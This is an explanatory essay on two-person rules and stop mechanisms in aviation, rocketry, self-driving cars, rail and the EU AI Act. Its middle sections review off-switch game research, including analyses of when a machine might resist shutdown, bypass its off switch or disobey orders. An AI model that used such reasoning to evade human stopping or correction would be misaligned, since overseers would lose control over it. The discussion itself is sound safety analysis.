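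Defence Blog reports that the system works without any action from the pilot, who can override it. The override protects against a faulty map or sensor. Because overriding takes a deliberate action, the system can still rescue an unconscious pilot. Edwards AFB, where the U.S. Air Force tested the system, describes a foreign trainee who passed out in a turn and survived because the aircraft recovered by itself. A disoriented pilot is a harder case, since he might wrongly believe the aircraft is climbing and override a recovery that is saving his life.

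The U.S. Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to F-16s in September 2014. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it saved two pilots within four months, while two others died in crashes of the kind it prevents. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated page from the aircraft's manufacturer, gives the latest count as 12 saves, covering 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an earlier count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and the laboratory says the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes. The saves are good evidence that it works, but both counts come from organisations that developed it, and neither source reports how often it interrupted a pilot needlessly.

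### The officer who could destroy a rocket

Because a rocket that veers off course may fall on a town, American launch sites for decades gave a safety officer on the ground the power to destroy it. Vandenberg Space Force Base's *30th safety personnel prove integral to automated system's integration* describes how the officer compared tracking data with the planned trajectory and a set of protected zones. If the rocket broke the limits, the officer sent one command to arm the explosive charges and another to fire them and disperse the fuel. The commands went to a separate receiver, so the rocket's guidance system could not block them.

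Mobility Engineering's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable* says that, after allowing for the time needed to send the command, the officer had about 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide. The average driver in the takeover experiments needed about as long just to take control of a car. The officer might endanger the public by waiting or destroy a healthy rocket by acting too soon.

In the automated version, engineers and safety staff agree on the limits before launch and load them into a safety computer on the rocket. Spaceflight Now's *Auto-destruct system seen as a key to ramping up launch tempos* explains that this computer tracks whether the rocket stays inside its corridor and meets the other criteria, and fires the charges if it does not. People still make the difficult judgement, but they do so weeks earlier, much as pilots calculate their takeoff decision speed at the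 gate.

The main reasons for the change were practical. *Air Force Eastern Range innovates, expedites access to space*, a 2017 article by Herman, an Air Force officer, mentions ageing range equipment and a shrinking staff who had to support at least as many launches as before. The first launch to use the automated system was a SpaceX Falcon 9 on 19 February 2017, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SpaceX Launch Pioneered Autonomous Termination System*.

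The same magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo* gives the commander's estimate that a launch with a human destruct officer needs about 16 range systems, while an automated launch needs about five. Defense Daily reports that a memo from the head of the U.S. Space Force required launch companies to switch to automation by 1 October 2025. The ranges would support the old method only for existing test programmes, and only until October 2030.

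These results concern cost and the pace of launches. They do not show whether the computer makes fewer mistakes than the officer did, and launches that go badly wrong are too rare for an easy comparison. In May 2017, safety officials in New Zealand destroyed Rocket Lab's first Electron rocket after they stopped receiving its data. The company later said that the rocket had been flying normally and that a contractor had set up ground equipment incorrectly. A computer on board would not have needed the data link to the ground.

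In April 2023, SpaceX's first full Starship rocket began tumbling, and its automated system fired explosive charges to destroy it. Elon Musk, the company's head, said that the rocket then took about 40 seconds to break up, far longer than expected. Firing the charges was the right decision, but they were too weak to break up the rocket quickly.

### The off-switch game

TCAS, Auto GCAS and the safety computer on a rocket don't choose whether to accept a person's decision, because engineers settled that in advance. A more capable machine that pursues a goal might have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it usually can't achieve the goal once it is off. This is called the shutdown problem.

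*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that a machine could have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the paper's model, a robot is trying to do what is best for a person but does not know exactly what that is. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Being off is worth 0, and the action is worth an amount U that the person knows and the robot does not.

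If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other choices. The person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, which prevents a mistake by the robot's own standard. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, even if it is very confident that the action is good.

Suppose that the action is worth either +10 or −10, and that the robot is right to think it good with probability p. Acting at once is then worth

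10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1).

Now suppose that the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. The robot gains 10 if the action is good and the person allows it, and loses 10 if it is bad and the person mistakenly allows it. Waiting is therefore worth

10p(1 − ε) − 10(1 − p)ε = 10(p − ε).

Waiting is worth 10(1 − p − ε) more than acting. It is therefore better than acting only if ε is below 1 − p, that is, if the person errs less often than the robot would if it acted. (If p is below one half, the alternative to waiting is to switch off, and waiting is better if ε is below p.) A robot that is right 80 per cent of the time gets 6 by acting. It gets 8 by waiting for a person who never errs, 7 if the person errs 10 per cent of the time, and 5 if the person errs 30 per cent of the time.

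This two-probability version is a simplification, which *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) also uses. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a more general formula that lets the gains and losses differ in size and lets the person err more often on good actions than on bad ones. If a good action is worth G and a bad one costs L, and the person errs equally often on both, their formula implies that waiting beats acting when

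(1 − p)(1 − ε)L > pεG.

A robot should be 95 per cent sure before it overrules a person who errs 5 per cent of the time, if a bad action would do as much harm as a good one would do good. If a bad action would do ten times as much harm, the robot should be about 99.5 per cent sure.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled human error differently, by assuming that people err less when more is at stake. Under their formula, a person who errs 5 per cent of the time when the stakes are 10 would err about 43 per cent of the time when they are 1, and 0.3 per cent when they are 20. This is reasonable for someone with time to think, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide and made the wrong decision even though the stakes were very high.

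They also assumed that the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution, with average μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is then

σ² × (how strongly the person's choice depends on U) − |μ| × (the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess).

The first term is the value of the person's judgement, which grows as the robot becomes less certain. The second is what the robot would lose if the person pressed the switch at random. If only random events such as lightning could trip the switch, only the second term would apply, and the robot would have no reason to keep the switch.

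The researchers accept that a machine should sometimes refuse. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to offer the child a large red off switch. The car's estimate of what it should do is fairly reliable, and the toddler's decisions would add almost no information.

### When the machine is too sure of itself

The robot has to rely on its own estimate of p. Suppose it is really right 80 per cent of the time, and the person errs 5 per cent of the time. The table shows what the robot calculates for different levels of confidence.

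| Robot's own estimate of p | Calculated value of acting | Calculated value of waiting | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (correct) | 6.0 | 7.5 | Waits |
| 90% | 8.0 | 8.5 | Waits |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.0 | Either |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 | Acts |

A robot that estimates it is right 99 per cent of the time acts without asking, because it calculates that this will gain it 0.4. It actually gets 6, when asking would have got it 7.5, so it loses 1.5 on each decision. Its reasoning is sound, but its estimate of its own accuracy is wrong. This robot would benefit most from a person's judgement, but its error leads it to bypass the switch.

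Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that is more uncertain than it should be keeps asking about things it could have handled, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. Their main result also requires that asking carry no penalty. In the example, a correctly calibrated robot gains 1.5 by waiting, so it should act without asking if each question would take more than 1.5 units of the person's time. *The Oversight Game* (2025) therefore treats human attention as limited and models when a system should use it, without relying on the system's uncertainty about what people want.

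A robot that can learn from another source may also have less reason to keep the switch, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose it could disable the switch, consult a record that is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, and then decide. By the same formula, this is worth 10(0.8 − 0.01), or 7.9, compared with 7.5 for asking the person. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists this among the conditions for deference, along with a calibrated machine and a reasonably rational person.

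A more basic objection is that the game assumes the robot already has the goal of doing what is best for the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that giving a machine that goal is a difficult open problem. A robot with some other goal would learn nothing useful to that goal from a person's decision to switch it off.

### Orders and missing considerations

The off-switch game covers one decision, but *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a series of orders, which a robot uses to infer what a person wants. If the person sometimes gives bad orders and the robot's model of people is correct, the robot does better by acting on its inferences than by always obeying. Eventually it obeys an order only when that is the best choice. The more errors the person makes, the more the robot can gain by disobeying in the long run, but it takes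 longer to learn what the person wants because the orders are poorer evidence.

The result changes when the robot's model leaves out something its owner cares about. Suppose a delivery robot accounts for distance and battery use but not noise. If its owner sends it the long way round to avoid disturbing a hospital at night, the robot can only interpret the order as a mistake. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model lacked relevant considerations disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant considerations obeyed more than it needed to at first, but still learned to outperform one that always obeyed.

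Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to detect a flawed model of a person's preferences. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it infers the person's preferences from that order alone and checks whether they would have led it to take the same action. If its model is good, the actions should nearly always match, because almost any sensible order fits some set of preferences. If they often differ, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders but should err on the side of obedience for now.

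### When the machine knows something the person does not

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and shows that a robot may do better by bypassing the switch, even when it has the right goal and the person is perfectly rational.

Their example is an assistant that helps someone delete files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

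| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell which type of code it has. The person refuses on version 1.0, because the average result would be −1, and agrees on version 2.0, because it would be +2. The average over all four cases is 1.

The pair's average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. A mistake on legacy code loses the pair only 1, and the person can now infer from a question that the code is modern.

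Giving the person more information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant always to ask. If the person sees the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to ask about one type of code and run the other without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to about 1.33, although the person controls fewer decisions.

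Garber and colleagues also show that an assistant can always defer if it can tell the person everything it has observed. In the file example, the person would then choose correctly in all four cases, for an average of 2, which is better than either plan. This is a practical reason to make a system report what it knows before it asks for a decision. Partial communication is less dependable because letting the assistant send one extra message can make it defer less. They leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

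### A stop that does not depend on the machine's estimate

These results give designers a reason to keep the power to stop a system separate from the system's own calculation. Suppose a robot reports 99 per cent confidence, but its designers suspect it is right only 80 per cent of the time. They could make it wait for approval from a person who errs 5 per cent of the time. If a good action gains 10 and a bad one loses 10, waiting gains 1.5 per decision if the robot is overconfident as they suspect, and loses 0.4 if its reported confidence is accurate. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the chance of overconfidence is above about 21 per cent. If a bad action loses 100 instead, waiting is better in both cases. The robot can't do this calculation for the designers, because it would rely on the confidence figure they doubt.

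One way to remove the calculation is to rank the robot's goals. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a system separate goals for accepting a person's decision and keeping the switch working, and places them above its task. No gain the system expects from the task, however large, can then outweigh them. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a system that compares only outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, so it has no reason to give anything up to resist shutdown and run longer. *Corrigibility Transformation* objects that this design can make the system perform worse, and that the system may treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain.

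A system should not obey every stop request either, as the toddler in the car shows. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore defines the problem relative to particular circumstances. In those circumstances, a system should shut down when asked and should not try to prevent people from asking. The paper also drops Thornley's requirement that a system never cause such a request, since a system about to do something catastrophic perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it.

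All these designs rely on engineers getting the intended goals or rules into the machine. If training produces something else, the proofs no longer apply. A physically separate stop works even if the machine has the wrong goals, provided that the machine can't interfere with it. For example, the old destruct receiver could blow up a rocket on command even if the rocket's guidance system was faulty.

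Even with a separate stop, someone or something must decide when to use it. Rocket engineers could hand that decision to a computer because they can define a safe corridor before launch and measure whether the rocket has left it. Nobody can define such a complete boundary for a system that writes software and sends e-mails, so people have to judge many of its actions as they arise, often with less information than the system has.

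## What happens when a second operator is added or removed?

Paying a second person to watch a machine is expensive, and most of the time that person has nothing to do. Employers therefore try to cut the position, usually when new equipment seems to do the same work, and regulators have to decide whether to let them. It is hard to tell from accident records whether the second person was needed, as decisions about test cars, freight trains and airliners show.

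### The empty seat in Uber's test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The operator behind the wheel was streaming a television show on her phone. Six months earlier, Uber would have assigned a second operator to ride with her.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how Uber went from two operators in each car to one. Originally, one operator sat behind the wheel, ready to take over. The other, called an event tagger, sat in the front passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber fitted a tablet that made note-taking simpler and gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel, which allowed it to run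 more cars.

The tablet replaced most of the tagger's listed duties, which did not include watching the driver. But a person in the passenger seat can also see the road and what the driver is doing. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed both a second chance to spot a hazard and a reminder to the driver of her responsibilities. Uber had also given her more to do, since she now had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

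Uber had weakened other safeguards too. The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the woman's movements. The emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

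Uber's software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and discarded her earlier movements each time the classification changed, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but held off braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause it could no longer avoid the collision, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking would only reduce the force of an impact. The design reduced false stops by relying on the operator to catch dangers the software missed.

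While the car was moving, the operator spent 34 per cent of the time looking at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

A tagger's shout might not have saved the woman. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, and somebody had to brake fully within the next 1.9 seconds to stop in time. The tagger would have had to notice her and call out before the driver looked up and reacted, and drivers in the takeover experiments needed about 2.7 seconds on average to respond. Later braking could still have made the impact less severe. A tagger would probably have helped mainly by deterring the driver from watching television for 39 minutes beforehand, because few people would do that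 next to a colleague who might report them.

Uber filmed its operators and could have used the videos to test that idea. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. Operators worked in pairs for part of that period and alone for the rest, so a comparison might have shown whether they used their phones more when alone. But managers seldom watched the videos except after a complaint, and they kept no record of how many they had checked. They had apparently never reviewed this operator, who had driven the route 73 times and received an award for her performance.

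Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car, and made the second explicitly responsible for watching the road as well as taking notes. It also installed a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. It kept Volvo's braking on, removed the one-second pause, rewrote the software that predicts where people will walk, and cut the maximum speed from 45 to 25 miles an hour. According to Uber's own simulation, the new software would have braked more than four seconds before the impact. Any later improvement in safety could have come from any of these changes, so this case does not show how much the second operator improved safety.

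Uber's record before the crash was no better a guide to the risk. Its cars had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. American drivers have about 1.2 fatal accidents for every 100 million miles. A system with ten times that rate would have had only about a 6 per cent chance of a fatal accident in the distance Uber's cars had driven.

### Robotaxis with nobody on board

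Robotaxi companies have since removed the operator from the car altogether, usually in stages. Tesla opened its service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, who had no steering wheel but could tell the car to pull over or stop in its lane. In January 2026, Tesla began offering some rides without this employee.

Waymo, the largest American operator, carries passengers with no employee on board. Its remote staff do not normally watch a car continuously or steer it. When the software cannot tell whether a road is closed, for example, it sends them a question and then decides how to use the answer. In early 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 of these assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. An assistant can respond to a request for help but is unlikely to notice when a car is about to make a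 mistake that its software has not detected.

Passengers can end a ride early by pressing a button that makes the car find a place to pull over instead of stopping in its lane. But pulling over is not always safe. In October 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but its software misread the collision and tried to reach the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. A person in the car would presumably have known she was underneath it.

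Remote help can also fail for many cars at once. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars could cross many of the junctions without help but sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm. So many requests arrived together that responses were delayed, and cars stopped and blocked traffic. An onboard monitor watches only one car, so a city-wide fault does not create a queue of requests.

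The newest American state rules focus on what happens when a driverless car gets into trouble. Since July 2026 California has required these cars to have a voice link between emergency workers and remote staff. Companies must also direct their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of an official's request. Since May 2026 companies in Texas have needed the state's authorisation, which it can suspend, to run driverless cars commercially. They must also state that the car can reach a safe condition if its automation fails. Neither law requires an employee in the car, so the software decides whether to brake in the seconds before a collision.

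### Two people on a freight train

American freight train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two by the 1990s. The engineer drives, while the conductor leads the crew, manages the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. Some smaller railroads now run trains with only an engineer.

Pressure for a federal rule followed a disaster in Canada. In July 2013, a crude-oil train with a one-person crew ran away and derailed in the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic, causing fires and explosions that killed 47 people. The engineer had parked the train for the night with too few hand brakes applied. A second crew member might have noticed, but Canadian investigators could not conclude that one would have prevented the accident. The railway also had weak training and poor maintenance.

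The US Federal Railroad Administration proposed a two-person minimum for train crews in 2016 and withdrew the proposal in 2019, saying its accident data did not establish that one-person trains were less safe. A court overturned the withdrawal in 2021, and the agency issued the rule in April 2024 as *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements*.

The rule allows one-person crews under some conditions. Small and medium railroads can keep one-person operations that they had run for at least two years, and can start new ones without hazardous cargo if they notify the agency and meet certain conditions. One condition is having an alerter, which sounds an alarm when the engineer has done nothing for a while and brakes the train if there is still no response. The largest railroads, and any railroad that wants to start carrying hazardous cargo with one person, must submit a risk assessment and convince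 the agency that the operation will be at least as safe as with two. They must then report safety data every year.

Lassen (2024), in *FRA issues rule requiring two-person train crews*, reported that the Association of American Railroads called the rule "unfounded and unnecessary" on the day it came out. Six railroads and two trade associations later challenged it in court, arguing that the agency had "no data suggesting that one-person crews are less safe than two-person crews".

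The Eleventh Circuit's opinion in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026) summarises the other kinds of evidence the agency relied on. Some freight trains are now nearly three miles long, which makes them harder to run. Agency-sponsored studies described how much mental work and teamwork the job involves. Railway workers recounted close calls in which two people together had averted an accident. Some tasks, such as securing a train with a hand brake, need someone other than the engineer.

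The hand brake is the strongest of these points because it does not depend on statistics. A lone engineer who has to stay at the controls can't also walk back along the train. The second person in a two-person rule usually provides presence, checking, joint action or a veto, but here the conductor provides an extra pair of hands. After an oil train hit a derailed grain train at Casselton, North Dakota, in December 2013, the crew helped keep the fire from spreading, which was useful whether or not anyone could have prevented the collision.

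The close calls are weaker evidence. They show that a second person sometimes helps, but nobody counted the trips on which the second person distracted the engineer or made no difference, and many of the people who told the stories had jobs at stake. More than 98.5 per cent of about 13,500 public comments supported the rule, but that support doesn't measure its effect.

The agency also noted that the rate of accidents caused by human error rose by more than 40 per cent between 2013 and 2022. But the biggest railroads had two people on their trains throughout, because labour agreements kept all of them from using one-person crews, as Vantuono notes in *FRA Crew Size Rule*. The agency used the rise as a reason to avoid further upheaval, and it may be one, but it can't show that removing the conductor causes accidents.

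The same fact undermines the railroads' argument. If only smaller companies run one-person trains, comparing one-person with two-person trains largely means comparing small railroads with large ones. Differences in speed, length, cargo and traffic could hide a danger or make one seem to exist.

On 11 August 2026 the court upheld the rule 2–1, holding that the law does not require agencies to have "gold-standard quantitative data" before they act. The judges considered only whether the agency had been reasonable and explained itself, so their decision does not establish that two people are safer than one. NTU, a taxpayers' group that opposes the rule, still maintains in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* that one-person crews have operated safely. The engineers' union BLET thanked the Trump administration for defending a rule that its predecessor had written.

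The rule remains in force, and the online federal code still contained it on 13 August 2026 (eCFR, *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements*, 2024). The railroads' trade associations were then considering their options, according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule*. That headline is wrong, because the court rejected the challenge.

### The cockpit rule after Germanwings

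On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 waited until the captain had left the cockpit, locked the door and set the autopilot to descend into the French Alps. All 150 people on board died. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of September 2001 to keep hijackers out. Crew outside could enter an emergency code, which opened the door after a delay unless someone inside denied entry. That veto protects the aircraft when the danger is in the cabin, but on this flight it let the co-pilot keep the captain out.

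Three days later the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot left, a flight attendant would usually come in. German airlines adopted the practice at once.

A flight attendant can't normally judge whether a pilot has chosen the right altitude, but one in the cockpit would only have needed to open the door. The descent lasted about ten minutes, and the captain was knocking for much of it. Another person's presence might also have discouraged the co-pilot from trying, although he could have attacked or deceived a flight attendant who was alone with him.

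EASA relaxed its advice in 2016 and let airlines decide whether to keep the rule after assessing their own risks. In April 2017 Lufthansa's airlines and other German carriers announced that they would drop it. They said a review had found no gain in safety and some new risks. Each time a flight attendant took a pilot's place in the cockpit, the armoured door stayed open longer, and an attacker could more easily predict when it would open. The rule also gave many more people regular access to the cockpit, and airlines had not screened all of them as closely as pilots.

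These reasons are plausible, but two years was too short a time to test them. In the decade before 2017, pilots alone in the cockpit are known to have deliberately crashed two airliners, one in Namibia in 2013 and the Germanwings flight in 2015. The world's airlines made roughly 300 million flights in that decade, so the rate was about one such crash per 150 million flights. The Lufthansa group made about a million flights a year. Even without the rule, it had about a 99 per cent chance of having no such crash in two years.

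The risk from the open door is just as hard to measure. If the rule would prevent half of these crashes, it would save one aircraft in 300 million flights. It would do more harm than good if the extra door openings led to more than one equally deadly hijacking in the same number of flights. No airline flies enough to find out whether such a hijacking is more likely than a crash the rule would prevent.

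Later safety records won't settle the question either, because since 2021 regulators have also required European airlines to assess pilots' psychological fitness before employing them and to give them access to a support programme. If no pilot repeats the Germanwings crash, the reason could be these measures, the airlines that kept the cockpit rule, or luck.

### One pilot awake in cruise

A flight attendant in the cockpit adds a second person but not a second pilot. For long flights, aircraft manufacturers have proposed keeping two pilots on board but letting one sleep while the other flies alone, an arrangement called extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs). They reason that cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to handle long stretches of cruise, according to *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025). Single-pilot operations (SiPOs)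 would go further, with only one pilot for the whole flight.

Very long flights now carry three or four pilots so that some can rest while two remain at the controls. An airline that needed only two pilots, with one flying while the other rests, would save a lot of money. ECA, which represents European pilots' unions, objects that the idea is a way to stretch the limits on flying hours by giving pilots more rest during the flight. Because the unions want to protect jobs and the manufacturers want to sell aircraft, a study for the regulator had more credibility than either group.

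EASA commissioned that study and required cruise with one pilot to be at least as safe overall as today's operations with two. The researchers considered workload, pilot incapacity, boredom, fatigue and sleep inertia, the grogginess people feel after waking. The study's *Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management* covers what happens when the pilot at the controls falls ill.

Present medical standards already depend on a second pilot. Under a traditional guideline in aviation medicine, a pilot may keep flying if his or her chance of sudden incapacity is below 1 per cent a year, which is about one in a million per hour. Only about a tenth of a flight is so critical that a sudden collapse could cause a crash, and the guideline assumes that the other pilot fails to take over in one case in 100. The chance of a fatal accident is therefore

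1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in a billion per hour.

In cruise, the autopilot keeps the aircraft level if the pilot collapses, so the danger is that nobody notices. If airlines made 1,000 long flights a day, each with one pilot alone for six hours, one of the lone pilots would collapse about every five months at the guideline's limit. A person or a system would have to detect each collapse, and pilots who doze off are much more common and harder to detect.

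The second pilot then has to wake up, reach the controls and understand the situation. On Air France 447, the captain was resting when the autopilot disconnected. He returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half later, less than three minutes before the crash, and did not realize in time that the aircraft had stalled. The accident shows that a returning pilot may need longer to understand an emergency than to reach the cockpit. Two other pilots were already at the controls, so it does not show that a second pilot is always enough.

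The study ended in June 2025. African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* quotes its conclusion that nobody can currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the risks that today's cockpits could not adequately reduce: incapacity, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking between pilots. The observers in airline cockpits found that cross-checking is far from perfect, but a pilot flying alone has no second pilot to do it at all.

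The study found that supporters of flying with one pilot in cruise could not yet show that it is as safe as flying with two. It did not show that flying with one is more dangerous, so it did not rule the practice out. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that the regulator paused its work on new rules. It will reconsider once manufacturers have developed and tested "smart cockpit" systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, recognise security threats and provide an automatic backup. That was still its position in September 2025.

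### Why a clean record settles little

Neither the US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) nor the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had enough accident data to determine whether a second operator was needed. In 2019 the FRA cited the lack of data as a reason not to require one. In 2024 it made the larger railroads prove that they could do without one, and EASA asked the same of aircraft manufacturers. When accidents are rare, whether a second operator is required depends largely on which side has the burden of proof.

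If n trips pass without an accident, the true accident rate could plausibly still be as high as 3 in n, because even at that rate there would be about a 5 per cent chance of no accident in n trips. An airline that made 100 flights a day with one pilot in cruise would complete 365,000 in ten years. If none crashed, the true rate could still be as high as one in 122,000, while airlines today have roughly one fatal accident in several million flights.

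Comparing two arrangements requires even more data. The table shows roughly how many accidents would have to happen for a study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, if both arrangements made the same number of trips.

| Effect of removing the second person | Accidents with two people | Accidents with one person |
|---|---|---|
| Accident rate doubles | 23 | 46 |
| Accident rate rises by half | 78 | 117 |
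| Accident rate rises by a tenth | 1,650 | 1,810 |

Finding out from accidents alone whether a second pilot halves the risk would take 46 airliner crashes. Nobody would allow that, so regulators need other evidence.

The easiest way to assess the effect of removing a second operator is to list what that person actually does, including things that are not in the job description. Uber's managers compared the tablet with the tagger's written duties and overlooked the value of a witness in the next seat. In a better review, they would have asked what else could go wrong with that seat empty, and what would catch it. Such a list can show that a task has no replacement, as with the hand brake, but not how often the task will be needed.

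Simulators can supply some of the missing numbers. Researchers could randomly assign pilots to fly a long cruise alone or in pairs, have one pilot pretend to collapse or simulate a slow fuel leak, and record how long somebody takes to respond properly. If lone pilots missed 20 per cent of these problems and pairs missed 10 per cent, about 200 runs of each arrangement would probably reveal the difference. The drawback, as in the driving simulators, is that volunteers expect something to happen.

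A railroad could compare how often one-person and two-person trains brake late, exceed a speed limit or set off the alerter, provided that they run on similar routes. These events are much more common than crashes, so a difference would appear sooner. The counts should come from automatic recorders, because a lone engineer can keep a mistake quiet, while a conductor might report it. Voluntary reports could therefore make one-person trains look safer than they are. The railroads would also have to show that the events they count lead to accidents.

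None of these methods works well against a pilot who intends to crash. Volunteers can't convincingly simulate that intention, and a pilot who has it may fly perfectly until acting on it. To assess this danger, airlines have to work out from the aircraft's layout who can be alone at the controls, who can open the cockpit door, and how long the others have to get in.

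## How do two-person rules work for AI systems in use?

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires at least two people to separately verify and confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before an organisation acts on it (European Commission, *Article 14*). Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. For other high-risk systems, the act requires human oversight and a way to halt the system in a safe state, but it does not require two people.

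Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 17* explains that a remote biometric identification system identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. An example is a stadium camera that compares every visitor with photographs of banned fans. A passport gate does not count, because it only checks whether a traveller is the person in the passport.

The meaning of "separately" is unclear. The preamble to the act, in Holistic AI's *Recital 73*, explains that one of the two people may be the system's operator, and that automatically logging both verifications could be enough. It does not mention whether the second person may see the first one's answer. A guard could therefore confirm a match, tell a colleague "that's him", and wait for the colleague to click. Like two signatures on a hospital chart, the log would not show whether the two checks were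 independent.

Systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt only if EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. But these are the uses in which a wrong match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. Urgency might justify the exemption when police are looking for an armed suspect in a crowd, but it is a poor reason when they are searching last week's recordings. For such searches, another article bars police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output, so at least one person has to consider the match.

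The two-person requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force six days earlier, according to the National Law Review, postponed it to 2 December 2027. Under the amendment's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the act covers systems already on the market or in use by then only if their design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private stadium that installed cameras in November 2027 and never significantly changed the system might never need the second check, although data-protection law would still restrict what the stadium could do.

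### Do two people match faces better than one?

Matching unfamiliar faces is harder than most people expect. In 2014 David White and colleagues reported that Australian passport officers accepted 14 per cent of photographs that showed someone other than the person in front of them. In 2015 Andrew Dowsett and Mike Burton found that pairs who discussed each decision matched faces more accurately than individuals, and that the weaker partner kept some of the improvement when later working alone.

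These findings support adding a second person, but Article 14(5) requires both people to confirm an alert rather than give a joint answer. This reduces wrongful stops but also makes it easier for a banned fan to get in. Suppose, for illustration, that the stadium's cameras raise 60 alerts, of which 10 are correct, and each checker confirms 80 per cent of the correct alerts and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. In the last row, "high dependence" has the same meaning as in nuclear reliability analysis and applies to both kinds of error.

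| Who must confirm | Banned fans stopped, out of 10 | Innocent visitors stopped, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 8 | 10 |
| Two people, independent | 6.4 | 2 |
| Two people, high dependence | 7.2 | 6 |

Two independent checkers would save eight innocent visitors from being stopped. Two who tend to agree with each other would save only four.

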